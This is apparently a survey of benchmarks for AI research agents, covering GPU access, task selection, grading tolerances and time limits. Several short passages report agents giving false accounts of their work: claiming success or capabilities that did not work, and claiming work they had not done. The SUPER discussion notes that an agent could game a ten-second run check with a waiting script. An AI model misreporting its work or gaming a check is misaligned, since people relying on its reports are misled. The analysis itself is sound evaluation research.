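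The CPU-only machine also kept all 36 virtual CPUs and the full 24 hours, 48 times as long as *SUPER* allows. A model that takes 20 minutes to train on the A10 would still finish within the day if the CPUs were 70 times slower. GPT-4o had time to spare, since it earned many of its medals in the first couple of hours and extending its runs to 100 hours raised its score only to 11.8%. The result can't be generalized to a benchmark that removes the GPU and stops the run after half an hour.

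### Newer agents have more to lose

Agents now win medals in most of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, including many that involve training large image models. The agent in *ScienceFlow*, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, won medals in 70.2% of them, with up to two GPUs and 24 hours for each competition. Its developers list how many GPUs it used in each one.

| GPUs used | Competitions | Medal in at least one of three runs |
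|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| One | 61 | 44 |
| Two | 6 | 6 |

The four CPU-only medals were for classifying leaves, predicting the properties of transparent conductors, recommending clothes and solving an artificial exercise with tabular data. In the conductor competition, the agent took about five minutes on average to earn its first medal. A strong agent can win medals in some competitions without a GPU, but the table does not show how much a GPU helps, because the eight CPU-only competitions mostly involve tables, text or sensor readings rather than images, and the developers did not rerun them with a GPU or the others without one.

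The agent's estimated score with at most one GPU is 63.6%, a drop of 6.7 points. This estimate was calculated from the existing records, without rerunning anything. The three runs lose six, five and four medals, as one would expect if the six two-GPU competitions were simply counted as failures.

The real loss would probably be smaller. In four of those six competitions, the agent won its first medal within 12 hours on average. At half the speed, it would have needed just under 24 hours. It would then miss medals only in the other two, a loss of about 2.7 points, although some individual runs would be slower than the average.

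The same records allow a rough guess about the effect of removing the GPU. Of the 50 medal-winning competitions that used a GPU, 22 had an average first-medal time below 2.4 hours. If the CPUs were ten times slower and the agent changed nothing, it would still win a medal within a day in only those 22. Including the four medal-winning competitions that used no GPU, the total would fall from 54 to 26. This estimate is pessimistic, because the language model would take no longer to generate its output and a good agent would switch to training smaller models. It still suggests that the null result for GPT-4o is a poor guide to current agents. Repeating Chan and colleagues' experiment with a current agent would test this directly.

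How much an agent gains from extra GPUs depends heavily on its harness. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that gives each of eight workers its own GPU, so that eight GPUs complete about eight times as many experiments as one. After 24 hours, it ranked above 81.5% of human entrants on average in 30 MLE-bench competitions, compared with 72.7% for the best earlier agent. Some of that lead comes from better search and evaluation methods. AIRA2 had already passed the earlier agents after three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours.

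Letting an agent run several jobs at once can also make it perform worse. When Garikaparthi and colleagues allowed this, one agent started three training jobs, found their logs empty and spent its time trying to coordinate them. Its final method scored zero on all 11 seeds. Even the agent in *ScienceFlow*, which has a separate controller for assigning GPUs, used only 27.5% of GPU capacity on average across the 54 competitions with complete records.

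A test without GPUs can still be hard for recent agents. *ScienceFlow* tested five agents, all running the same DeepSeek model, on 12 scientific design tasks, with eight CPU cores and two hours for each task. On a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for the best possible result, the agents scored between 44.2 and 54.4. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the differences among the top four, all above 50, may be due to chance.

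### Getting research code to run on a GPU

In *SUPER*, making GPU code run on a CPU counts as solving the problem. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does not count falling back to the CPU as success if the machine has a GPU that the code can use. The benchmark has 51 tasks, each based on a published paper and its code. The agent starts on a new cloud machine without GPU drivers and has 10 to 60 minutes to get the code working.

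A hidden program then runs a small version of one of the paper's experiments. For AdaLoRA, a parameter-efficient method for fine-tuning language models, it trains on 64 examples for three steps and checks that the method's own output file appears. *SUPER* scales down experiments in the same way, but this check runs on an Nvidia L4 GPU. It takes minutes and still runs the GPU software.

Of the 51 tasks, 22 need a GPU, and all 22 are among the 25 AI tasks. The 26 tasks from computer systems and scientific computing need only CPUs. *DeployBench* does not report results by hardware, but its results by field come close:

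| Model | AI tasks (22 of 25 need a GPU) | Other tasks (none of 26 needs a GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 52% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 62% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 16% | 38% |
| Grok-4.20 | 8% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0% | 15% |

Four of the five models did worse on the AI tasks than on the systems tasks, which fits the designers' view that GPU set-up is a major difficulty in the AI tasks. However, the best model did equally well on both, and the two groups differ in more than hardware. For example, five of the systems tasks require building a custom Linux kernel, which is also difficult. Two older papers, on generative adversarial networks and on meta-learning, each appear in a CPU and a GPU version. Comparing the versions is the right way to isolate the GPU's effect, but two pairs are too few to measure it. All five models failed the GPU version of the generative adversarial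 networks task, where one diagnosis found the wrong version of an old library, missing CUDA tools and an outdated copy of another package.

The designers used an automated diagnosis of the failed runs to label each task with the problems that occurred. Of the 50 tasks that at least one model failed, 23 had GPU or CUDA problems, 41 had package problems, and 41 had compilation problems. A CPU-only test can still include many package and compilation problems. The labels are approximate because they come from keyword matching, and at least one task with a GPU label doesn't need a GPU.

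In many of the failed runs, the agent also didn't check its work, which could happen on any hardware. In 102 of 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own, and in 60 of those it reported success. On the AdaLoRA task, GPT-5.3-Codex installed a CUDA version of PyTorch, tested the method on a toy model and declared the job done. The real experiment then crashed because a standard library was missing.

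### CPU, one GPU and several GPUs

*ResearchEnvBench* compares CPU and GPU runs more directly by testing each environment at several levels. The agent gets a container with two RTX 4090 GPUs and working drivers, but no PyTorch and no CUDA development tools. It has to install what a repository needs without changing the original code. Hidden tests then check whether the code runs on a CPU, whether PyTorch can detect a GPU, and whether the code runs on one GPU and on both together. The tests skip levels that the repository does not support.

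| Agent | Runs on CPU | PyTorch sees GPU | Runs on one GPU | Runs on several GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 17/29 (59%) | 35/44 (80%) | 19/43 (44%) | 11/32 (34%) |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16/29 (55%) | 40/44 (91%) | 21/43 (49%) | 12/32 (38%) |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15/29 (52%) | 41/44 (93%) | 18/43 (42%) | 12/32 (38%) |
| NexAU, DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 | 16/29 (55%) | 41/44 (93%) | 21/43 (49%) | 11/32 (34%) |

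The pooled success rate for the four agents was 55% on a CPU, 46% on one GPU and 36% on several. The drop from CPU to one GPU is modest, and some of it may come from repositories that have no CPU version, which could be harder to install. Most of the difficulty was in getting the code to run at all. The high rates in the second column come from a shallow check, which doesn't establish that the repository's own code will run on the GPU. PyTorch detected the GPU in 89% of cases, but the repository's code ran on it in only about half as many.

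Extensions written in C++ or CUDA were a common cause of failure. The agent often has to compile them or find a prebuilt copy for exactly the right versions of PyTorch and CUDA. In Meta's Sapiens repository, two agents installed the image library mmcv and could import it, but its compiled part was missing. They spent 12.4 and 10.3 minutes and each filled more than 11 GB of disk without fixing this. The missing part stopped the program on the CPU too, so skipping the GPU tests would not have hidden the failure. Other repositories failed because the agent had not installed a logging tool or a second deep-learning framework that they needed.

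The agents often reported capabilities that didn't work. Across the 44 repositories, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 made 20 such claims and Codex made 4. Codex more often left uncertain fields blank, which avoided false claims but didn't make the code run any better.

Better models are now available than those tested in these two benchmarks, and they would probably score higher, but the cost figures are still useful. Agents in *ResearchEnvBench* took between 6.8 and 13.3 minutes per repository on average, so setting up all 44 occupies the two GPUs for roughly 5 to 10 hours. Even at the H100 price used earlier, each pass costs less than $40, excluding the final checks, so cost is a weak reason for leaving GPU set-up out of a benchmark. Some groups may still have trouble finding a machine with two GPUs.

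### Skills that a CPU-only task leaves out

Once the software is installed, much of the remaining work is making good use of the hardware. In *InferenceBench*, agents have two hours to build a fast server for a language model on an H100. They must choose software, number formats and memory settings that work together, and a bad combination can crash the server. In 117 of 180 runs, the final server passed the tests of answer quality and rule-following. The best agent made the model 8.1 times faster than a simple PyTorch version, while an automatic search over documented settings made it 11.5 times faster with the same two-hour limit.

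Agents can also write kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. *KernelArc* (2026) compares ways of organizing this work on a B200, a newer Nvidia GPU. With about 100 attempts per run, two agents that shared notes on what had worked achieved about twice the speedup of a single agent. The comparison used one kernel and five runs per setup, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A simpler skill is estimating how much GPU time a job needs. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) describes an agent that was allowed just under 12 GPU-hours but left some unused because it misjudged its running time and reserved too much.

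| Skill | What the agent has to do | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Installing GPU software | Make the driver, CUDA and PyTorch versions match | *DeployBench* |
| Building GPU extensions | Compile them, or find a copy that fits the installed versions | *ResearchEnvBench* |
| Using several GPUs | Divide the work and get the cards to communicate | *ResearchEnvBench* |
| Managing GPU memory | Choose number formats and batch sizes that fit on the card | *InferenceBench* |
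| Writing kernels | Rewrite single operations to suit a particular chip | *KernelArc* |
| Keeping GPUs busy | Run jobs side by side and stop those that leave a card idle | *ScienceFlow* |
| Estimating GPU time | Predict how long a job will take before reserving the hardware | *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* |

A CPU-only score could be a useful stand-in for these skills if the same agents did well with and without a GPU. The results by field in *DeployBench* offer some support for this. Gemini-3.1-Pro came third on both groups of tasks, and Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4-Mini were at the bottom of both. Of the top two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro led by three tasks on the CPU-only group and GPT-5.3-Codex led by five on the AI tasks. With about 25 tasks in each group, that reversal could easily be due to chance. A CPU-only test would probably have separated the strong models from the weak ones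 here, but it might not have identified the best model for GPU work.

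## Which tasks fit under the limit, and how small runs are graded

A compute cap also limits which research can enter a benchmark. *SUPER* cuts experiments down until they fit, while *CORE-Bench* uses published papers whose code was already quick to run. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence about an agent's ability on well-organized research that needs little compute, and may not carry over to other research.

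### From 5,090 capsules to 90 papers

Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code, data and software settings together in a package called a capsule. Capsules usually run with little effort, so the team could check many of them. Checking whether a paper's code still works can otherwise take hours, and the code often fails. In a 2022 reproducibility challenge, independent researchers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

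CodeOcean had 5,090 capsules, of which 1,657 used Python or R and came from computer science, social science or medicine. To qualify, a capsule had to be smaller than 10 GB, and its code had to run in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's machines. Both limits reflect the designers' own time and hardware.

The other conditions mostly made the tasks easier to write and grade. Each capsule needed a public paper, a README file, a fairly simple command that ran the code, and clearly labeled results. The designers also had to be able to reproduce the results on their own machines, with little variation between runs. They rejected one capsule that calculated a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second.

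The final 90 papers include 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. The designers wanted similar numbers from each field, but too few social-science and medical papers qualified. If the designers used nearly all of those that did, only about 10% of the social-science capsules and 20% of the medical ones met the conditions, even on a website built for runnable code. These rates combine all the conditions, so they don't show how many capsules the 45-minute limit removed.

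Selecting tasks this way can make a score misleading as a measure of research in general. Suppose a fifth of all research code would qualify, and an agent succeeds on 95% of it. Its success rate on all research code could be as low as 19%, if it fails on everything else, or as high as 99%, if it succeeds on everything else. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not narrow this range.

Untidy code is almost certainly harder for an agent, but it is less clear whether compute-heavy code is. A program that runs for three days is no harder to install than a fast one, but the agent has time to test fewer fixes.

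### Leaving out GPU work

When Bragg and colleagues added CORE-Bench to AstaBench, they dropped the papers that need a GPU, which left 37 of the 45 test papers. The best score they recorded, 56.8%, is 21 out of 37. On the full set, the same agent could have scored from 47% to 64%, depending on how it did on the other eight, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

*SUPER* applied a stricter filter to its automatically generated tasks. It started with 5,915 repositories and discarded those that could not be downloaded, had no README or relied on an outside language-model service. GPT-4o then answered four questions about each remaining repository, including whether the code could run on a CPU. Slow code was acceptable, but code that relied on GPU-specific methods or aimed to use GPUs more efficiently was not. Only 1,006 repositories passed all four questions, and 604 of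 them became tasks.

The filter also required support for at least one of ten model families, such as BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, the newest of which dates from 2023. The resulting tasks therefore include little research on large models or on training them with less compute. The filter probably rejected some usable repositories, because its example of a GPU-specific method was LoRA, which can run on a CPU. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. The designers acknowledge that their filter was conservative.

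### Three levels of difficulty

CORE-Bench turns each paper into three tasks with the same questions but different amounts of help. At the middle level, agents get a Dockerfile, a file of instructions that the program Docker follows to rebuild a working software environment.

| Level | What the agent gets | What it has to do | Best score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output | 60.0% |
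| Medium | The code, a Dockerfile and instructions | Run a Docker command and find the answers | 57.8% |
| Hard | The code and a README | Install the software, work out the right command, run it and find the answers | 21.5% |

There are 181 questions, between one and eight per paper. An agent gets credit for a paper only if it answers all of that paper's questions correctly. At least one question per paper has an answer that is hard to guess, such as an exact number.

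The best scores all came from GPT-4o running in CORE-Agent. Siegel and colleagues made this harness by adding hints and a check of the answer file to AutoGPT, a general-purpose harness. These changes took a few days and raised GPT-4o's score on the hard level from 6.7% to 21.5%.

GPT-4o scored only about two points lower when it had to run the code in a ready-made environment than when it just read finished output. It scored another 36 points lower when it also had to build the environment and work out the command. The agents' main problem was therefore getting the code to run, which they often had to do before the length of the experiment mattered. Some failures also came from reading the results. Even on the easy level, GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions about text correctly but only 59% of those about figures.

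### From 21% to a solved benchmark

Scores on the hard level rose slowly over the next year. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 33.3% for GPT-4.1 and 26.7% for GPT-5, both using the CORE-Agent harness. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result with that harness on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, at 51.1%.

The result that led the maintainers to declare the benchmark solved came from the researcher Nicholas Carlini in late 2025. In Carlini's harness, based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, compared with 42% in CORE-Agent. The maintainers reported this in December, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, along with results for three older models:

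| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, so the new harness did not improve every model's results. The maintainers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back stronger models.

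The maintainers also found problems in nine tasks. They removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. In the other eight, the grader had rejected answers that the maintainers judged correct. These corrections raised Opus 4.5's score from 35 out of 45 to 42 out of 44, or 95%. Most of the overall increase came from the earlier change of harness, which added 16 solved tasks, compared with seven from the corrections.

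In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the logs and found problems in 31 of the 45 tasks. Fifteen tasks had errors and 20 had shortcuts, including four that had both. A shortcut lets the agent answer without reproducing the result. For example, an agent could answer a question about the label of the blue line in a plot by guessing from the plotting library's default color order. Such problems had been hard to notice with 2024's agents because they seldom got far enough to run into them.

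Some tasks had errors that could make scores too low or shortcuts that could make them too high, so Nadgir and colleagues removed or repaired those tasks and added ten new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks in the resulting set, and the next four agents each solved 38, so the near-perfect scores don't depend on the shortcuts.

The harness still makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the corrected tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, but only 51% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 scored 92% in Claude Code, slightly lower than in CORE-Agent, but this may reflect the time limit, which was 45 minutes per task in Claude Code and five hours in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had seven failures between them in Claude Code, and five were timeouts. In one of those timeouts, Opus 4.6 had already calculated the right answer.

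### Do the scores carry over to other research?

Nadgir and colleagues also tested agents on 19 papers, mostly from engineering and physics. Two of the 12 agents solved all of them, and the lowest score was 84%. Success on CORE-Bench therefore seems to carry over to other fields. However, the designers had prepared these tasks in much the same way as those in CORE-Bench, and had discarded or repaired many that had errors.

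A second experiment used 20 machine-learning and social-science papers that the team had not selected for reproducibility. Five people tried to reproduce one result from each paper, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, a person started it and it then did all the work. For eight of the ten machine-learning papers, at least one attempt, with or without the agent, matched the published result.

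This is good evidence that agents can cope with code that nobody has checked in advance. It is weaker evidence about messy code in general, because the machine-learning papers had all won awards and may have had better documentation than most. It also provides little evidence about research that needs a lot of computation, because the team again chose only results they expected to reproduce in under 45 minutes. They ran the machine-learning papers' code on a GPU with 48 GB of memory, so the limit allowed more calculations than it would have on a CPU, but it still excluded training runs that take days.

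### Grading an accuracy from ten examples

An accuracy measured on ten examples can take only 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If a model is right on a share *p* of all examples, its accuracy on *n* randomly chosen ones has this standard error:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For *p* = 0.7, the standard error is about 0.145 with ten examples and 0.0145 with 1,000. If two models have true accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8 and each is scored on its own set of ten examples, the worse model will score higher about a fifth of the time.

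This noise matters much less in *SUPER*, because the grader compares the agent's accuracy with the expert's rather than using it to judge the model. The expert and the agent use the same ten examples, so an unusual sample affects both equally. The reference solutions are repeatable, so the tolerance of 0.01 only has to allow for tiny differences in arithmetic.

If the expert's model gets three of the ten examples right, an agent whose model gets nine right receives no credit for that number. This makes sense for a test of reproduction, but the score is therefore not evidence that an agent can build good models.

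The check can also miss mistakes, because two different models can get the same number of examples right. Suppose the expert's model got seven out of ten, and the agent's mistake leads to a model with a true accuracy of 0.6. If its errors are independent, that model has a 21% chance of getting exactly seven right. With 1,000 examples, its measured accuracy would almost never be within 0.01 of 0.7. Designers can reduce this risk without a longer run by asking for several numbers, or for a finer measure such as the loss, which also reflects how much probability the model gave to the correct answers.

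A fixed tolerance of 0.01 is a hundred times stricter for an accuracy written as 70.0 than for the same accuracy written as 0.70, so the task also has to specify the units.

### An interval from three runs

Some programs give a slightly different answer each time, for example because they start from random numbers. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran each capsule three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a new run 95% of the time. The grader accepts any answer in this range. The formula is:

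mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the *n* reference runs. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for variation in the new run and the 1/*n* for uncertainty about the mean. The factor *t* accounts for the fact that a few runs give only a rough idea of the true spread. It is 4.303 for three runs, and would approach 1.96 with a very large number. With three runs, the range is therefore:

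mean ± 4.303 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ mean ± 5 × s

If the three runs gave 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, the standard deviation would be 0.01 and the grader would accept any result from about 0.66 to 0.76. That range is wide enough that an agent with somewhat wrong settings could produce a result within it.

The formula also shows why the designers had to leave out results that vary a lot. The rejected capsule gave 0.42 and 0.78. If a third run had given 0.60, the interval would have extended from about −0.29 to 1.50, and the grader would have accepted any probability.

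Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, so this leniency has little effect on the overall score. If the intervals work as intended, they should reject a correct answer to fewer than one of those 17 questions on average. Ten reference runs would narrow the interval to about ±2.4 standard deviations. The seven extra runs would take at most about five hours per paper, and only papers with varying answers would need them.

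The interval also caused trouble when all three runs gave the same number, because *s* was then zero and the interval had no width. The grader rejected any answer that differed in the last decimal place. The maintainers found this problem, among others, in 2025. Nadgir and colleagues added a small tolerance at both ends of the interval. They also changed the grader to accept an unrounded answer when the reference was a rounded number from a figure.

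Three identical results don't prove that a program always gives the same answer. In one CORE-Bench task, three runs agreed, but several agents that seemed to have done everything right got a different result. Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. If a program gives a different answer in one run out of five, three runs will all give the usual answer about half the time.

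Software versions can change the answer too. In one reported case, a task's result with Python 3.12 and newer libraries differed from the reference result, which came from Python 3.6. At the hard level, the agent chooses the versions, so it could reproduce the experiment competently and still fail. Running the reference code more times on the same machine would not reveal this problem.

### Checking only that the script ran

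The automatically generated tasks in *SUPER* only require a script to run for ten seconds without an error. *SUPER* bases that minimum on the experts' solutions to other tasks. A shorter minimum would let through scripts that stop almost at once without reporting an error, for example because an option is missing.

On sub-problems with known answers, the ten-second check agreed with accuracy 69% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in that comparison was 41.6%, so a check that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed about 58% of the time. The ten-second check agreed with the landmark score 90% of the time when the designers counted an attempt as successful if it reached more than half of its landmarks. It is therefore a reasonable test of whether an experiment ran, but a weak test of whether the experiment gave the right answer.

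Some disagreements came from scripts that ran long enough to pass but failed later. Others came from scripts that produced the right answer and then crashed, for example while drawing a figure. Scripts that ran to the end with the wrong settings are probably the most common reason for the lower agreement with accuracy.

The check may also narrow the gap between models' scores. In the designers' harness, GPT-4o scored 14.4% on the expert-written tasks and GPT-4o-mini scored 5.6%. On 250 of the automatic tasks, they scored 18.8% and 14.8%. The two sets differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so the check may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

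Even a perfect agent would not reach 100% on the automatic tasks. The designers examined 100 of them and found that only 81 were feasible. Most of the others needed data or code that was no longer available.

The designers warn that an agent that knew about the check could manipulate it. Replacing the script with one that waits ten seconds might be enough. This is a particular risk if developers use the tasks for reinforcement learning, because training would reward the trick whenever an agent found it.

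## Time limits and the number of experiments an agent can run

An agent needs one successful run to reproduce a published result. When it is asked to build the best model it can, each run also helps it decide what to try next, so its score depends partly on how many experiments fit into the time limit. Agents write and test code much faster than people do, which helps them most when experiments are short.

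### Experiments per budget

If an agent runs one experiment at a time, then roughly:

experiments ≈ total time ÷ (agent's time per step + running time per experiment)

The agent's time per step covers reading the last result, deciding what to change and writing the code. Suppose an agent has two hours and takes three minutes per step. If each training run takes five minutes, it can complete 120 ÷ (3 + 5) = 15 experiments. If each run takes an hour, 120 ÷ (3 + 60) is about 1.9, so the agent finishes one experiment and runs out of time during the second.

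The next table compares this agent with an equally invented person who takes 30 minutes per step. Both have two hours.

| Running time per experiment | Agent's completed experiments | Person's completed experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 15 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 2 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 1 |

The agent works ten times as fast, but it completes ten times as many experiments only when the runs are very short. When each run takes an hour, working faster doesn't let it complete any more experiments.

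Suppose that 10% of the agent's ideas work, compared with 40% of the person's, and that each idea succeeds or fails independently. With five-minute runs, the agent has a 1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79% chance of finding at least one idea that works, and the person has a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance. With hour-long runs, each can test only one idea, so the chances are 10% and 40%. The shorter the runs, the more the result depends on how quickly a participant can test ideas rather than how well they choose them.

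The ideas an agent tries are rarely independent, so extra experiments are less valuable than this calculation suggests. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on a ResearchGym task in which a model must learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The agents gave their methods different names, but every method combined a small set of added parameters with a penalty for changing important ones. If that combination is wrong for the task, trying more variations of it is unlikely to help.

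Running experiments in parallel, as AIRA2 does on its eight GPUs, raises the count if the agent can keep track of them all.

### Thinking time and running time in practice

*Athanor* (2026) describes a 104-hour project in which agents worked on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Reasoning took up 15 hours of the agents' combined time, or 3.6%, and they spent most of the rest waiting for jobs. Agents that reasoned instantly could have run only about 4% more experiments. GPU time accounted for $10,800 of the project's total cost of about $11,800, so a model that chose better experiments could have saved a lot of money.

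The tasks in 1GC-7RC are much shorter. Claude Opus 4.7 launched an average of four training scripts in the 120 minutes allowed for image classification, or one every 30 minutes. In the 40 minutes allowed for forecasting electricity-transformer temperatures, it launched 16, or one every two and a half minutes. These intervals are averages, because an agent can run scripts side by side or stop them early.

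Kampa and colleagues counted the scripts for all seven agents. The middle column below gives the average count over the seven tasks, and the last column gives the average improvement over the supplied baseline.

| Model | Scripts per task | Improvement over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.9 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.9 | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.6 | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 | 29.3% |
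| Kimi K2.5 | 11.6 | 19.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.0 | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 13.3 | 18.8% |

Agents that launched more scripts tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.72, but with only seven agents this could be due to chance. It also doesn't mean that running fewer experiments would help a given agent, because the weaker models may have needed more attempts. Judging from the logs, many of the extra scripts seem to have been wasted. Qwen once launched 36 in a single run on a molecule-classification task, all using the same basic type of network, while Opus 4.7 typically tried three to seven different designs.

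GPT-5.5 used only half of its allotted time on average. It often trained two to four small models at once, blended their predictions and stopped when the blend scored well. It still got the best single result on four of the seven tasks. Kampa and colleagues think it stopped early to save tokens. A longer limit alone would probably not have changed its scores much.

1GC-7RC can't show how scores change with the time limit, because each task has only one limit. Comparing tasks with different limits doesn't help, because everything else differs too. A different limit might well favor different agents. On the language-modeling task, for example, Qwen trained a 24-layer model that did no better than an 8-layer model from Kimi K2.6. A larger model often needs more training before it outperforms a smaller one, so Qwen's choice might have worked better with a day instead of 40 minutes.

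### How scores rise with time

Several groups have given agents more time on Kaggle competitions, with results for GPT-4o, ScienceFlow and AIRA2. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026), a research system, also ran all 75 MLE-bench competitions with two time limits.

| Agent and measure | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in AIDE, medals in 75 competitions | 8.7% at 24 hours | 11.8% at 100 hours |
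| Pro² Agent, medals in 75 competitions | 70.7% at 24 hours | 76.0% at 48 hours |
| ScienceFlow, medals in the 22 easiest competitions | 77.3% at 12 hours | 80.3% at 24 hours |
| AIRA2, average percentile among human entrants in 30 competitions | 81.5 at 24 hours | 83.1 at 72 hours |

All four scores rose, but by a much smaller proportion than the time limit. GPT-4o had about four times as long and won about a third more medals. Pro² Agent won medals in four more competitions with the longer limit, but it was run only once at each limit. ScienceFlow's three full runs won medals in 54, 53 and 51 competitions, so a difference of four could be partly luck.

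When Chan and colleagues extended the time limit from 24 to 100 hours, they also raised the maximum number of solutions that AIDE could generate from 500 to 5,000. Under the old maximum, an agent that produced a solution every 2.9 minutes would have reached 500 as its 24 hours ended, and a faster one would have had to stop early. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the higher maximum.

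When an agent's best solution was saved and graded every hour, the number of medals sometimes fell as the run continued. The agent can't see the real test scores, so it has to choose a solution using its own estimate of quality. The more solutions it tries, the more likely it is that one of them looks good by luck. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that this kind of noise, not memorization of the data, explained why earlier agents had seemed to overfit during long searches. They gave AIRA2 a more consistent way of evaluating its solutions, and it kept improving, though only slightly, up to 72 hours.

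The agent in *ScienceFlow* had won a medal in 35 of the 75 competitions by hour four, and the final archive contains medals in 54. So about two-thirds of the successes came in the first sixth of the time. But in four competitions, all involving images, the first medal took more than 22 hours on average. One involved telling icebergs from ships in satellite radar images.

Both totals are higher than a typical single run would give, because a competition counts if any of the three runs won a medal. The developers reconstructed the four-hour figure from the logs of 24-hour runs, so it doesn't show what the agent would score with a four-hour limit. An agent told it had only four hours might have started with simpler models and won some medals sooner.

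How much an agent gains from extra time also depends on its harness. ScienceFlow can return to saved versions of its work, and it has a controller that decides which jobs to run. Its developers removed each feature in turn and repeated the 22 easiest competitions. Without saved versions, the agent scored 66.7% after both 12 and 24 hours. Without the controller, it scored 69.7% at both times. Only the complete system improved after the first 12 hours, and it gained just two medals across 66 attempts.

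### When more time stops helping

On ResearchGym, progress flattened after about nine hours. GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 in model fees for each run, and averaged 8.4 attempts at the main problem, or one every 86 minutes. Garikaparthi and colleagues found it spent much of the later time on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. They suspect it lost track of its work as its record of past steps grew. When they gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results didn't improve.

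The nine-hour figure comes from one model in one harness on five tasks, so it may not apply to other agents. The designers also extended only the best of three runs, which had the least room for improvement. The resumed agents may have carried over the same long record that was causing trouble, in which case a fresh agent with a short summary could have done better. The spending limit may also have mattered, since an average run on a task about matching images with text cost $9.66, close to the $10 limit.

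ResearchGym would have missed its best result with a much shorter time limit. That result came from a run that beat the published method on a task about explaining the predictions of time-series models. Agents took an average of 252 minutes to make their first attempt at this task, so a two-hour limit would probably have ended most runs before they produced anything to score. On a reinforcement-learning task, the first attempt took only 14 minutes on average, but the agents never came close to the published result.

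Dividing the time between several runs can also help. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 on 29 tasks with different time limits per run. Single runs kept improving as the limit rose. But when the experimenters fitted as many runs as they could into six hours and kept the best result, allowing each run more than three hours helped little. Even when told to use up to 12 hours, the agents finished much sooner on average.

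An evaluation can also have no time limit. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open research problems proposed by scientists and let them work until they stopped. Agents often quit before they had a complete paper, so the designers restarted them up to five times. The 135 papers took about 14 hours each to produce, and none met all the scientists' conditions. An automated check found integrity problems in 114, most often claims of work that the agent hadn't done or numbers that contradicted its own records. Removing the time limit was not enough to produce a paper that met all the conditions, but the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped, because there was no time-limited version for comparison.

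### People and agents on RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with human experts given the same amount of time. The benchmark, first released in 2024, has seven environments. In each one, the participant gets a starting solution to improve, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs and a way to score progress. One task is to speed up a GPU kernel, and another is to fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions. The designers collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and compared them with agents based on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

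| Total time per environment | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead of the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Agents would have appeared far better than experts at this kind of work on a benchmark with a two-hour limit, but worse on one that allowed a total of 32 hours.

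The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most solutions scored close to zero, but a few were very good, and only the best one counted. On the kernel task, both models produced kernels that ran faster than any the nine experts wrote. The designers acknowledge that their environments have clearer goals and faster feedback than most real research, which would favor the agents.

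The 32-hour result is the best of several separate attempts that total 32 hours. For the experts, this means four people working for eight hours each. One person working for 32 hours could do better by building on earlier work, or worse by getting stuck on a bad idea. The agents' total could also consist of many shorter runs.

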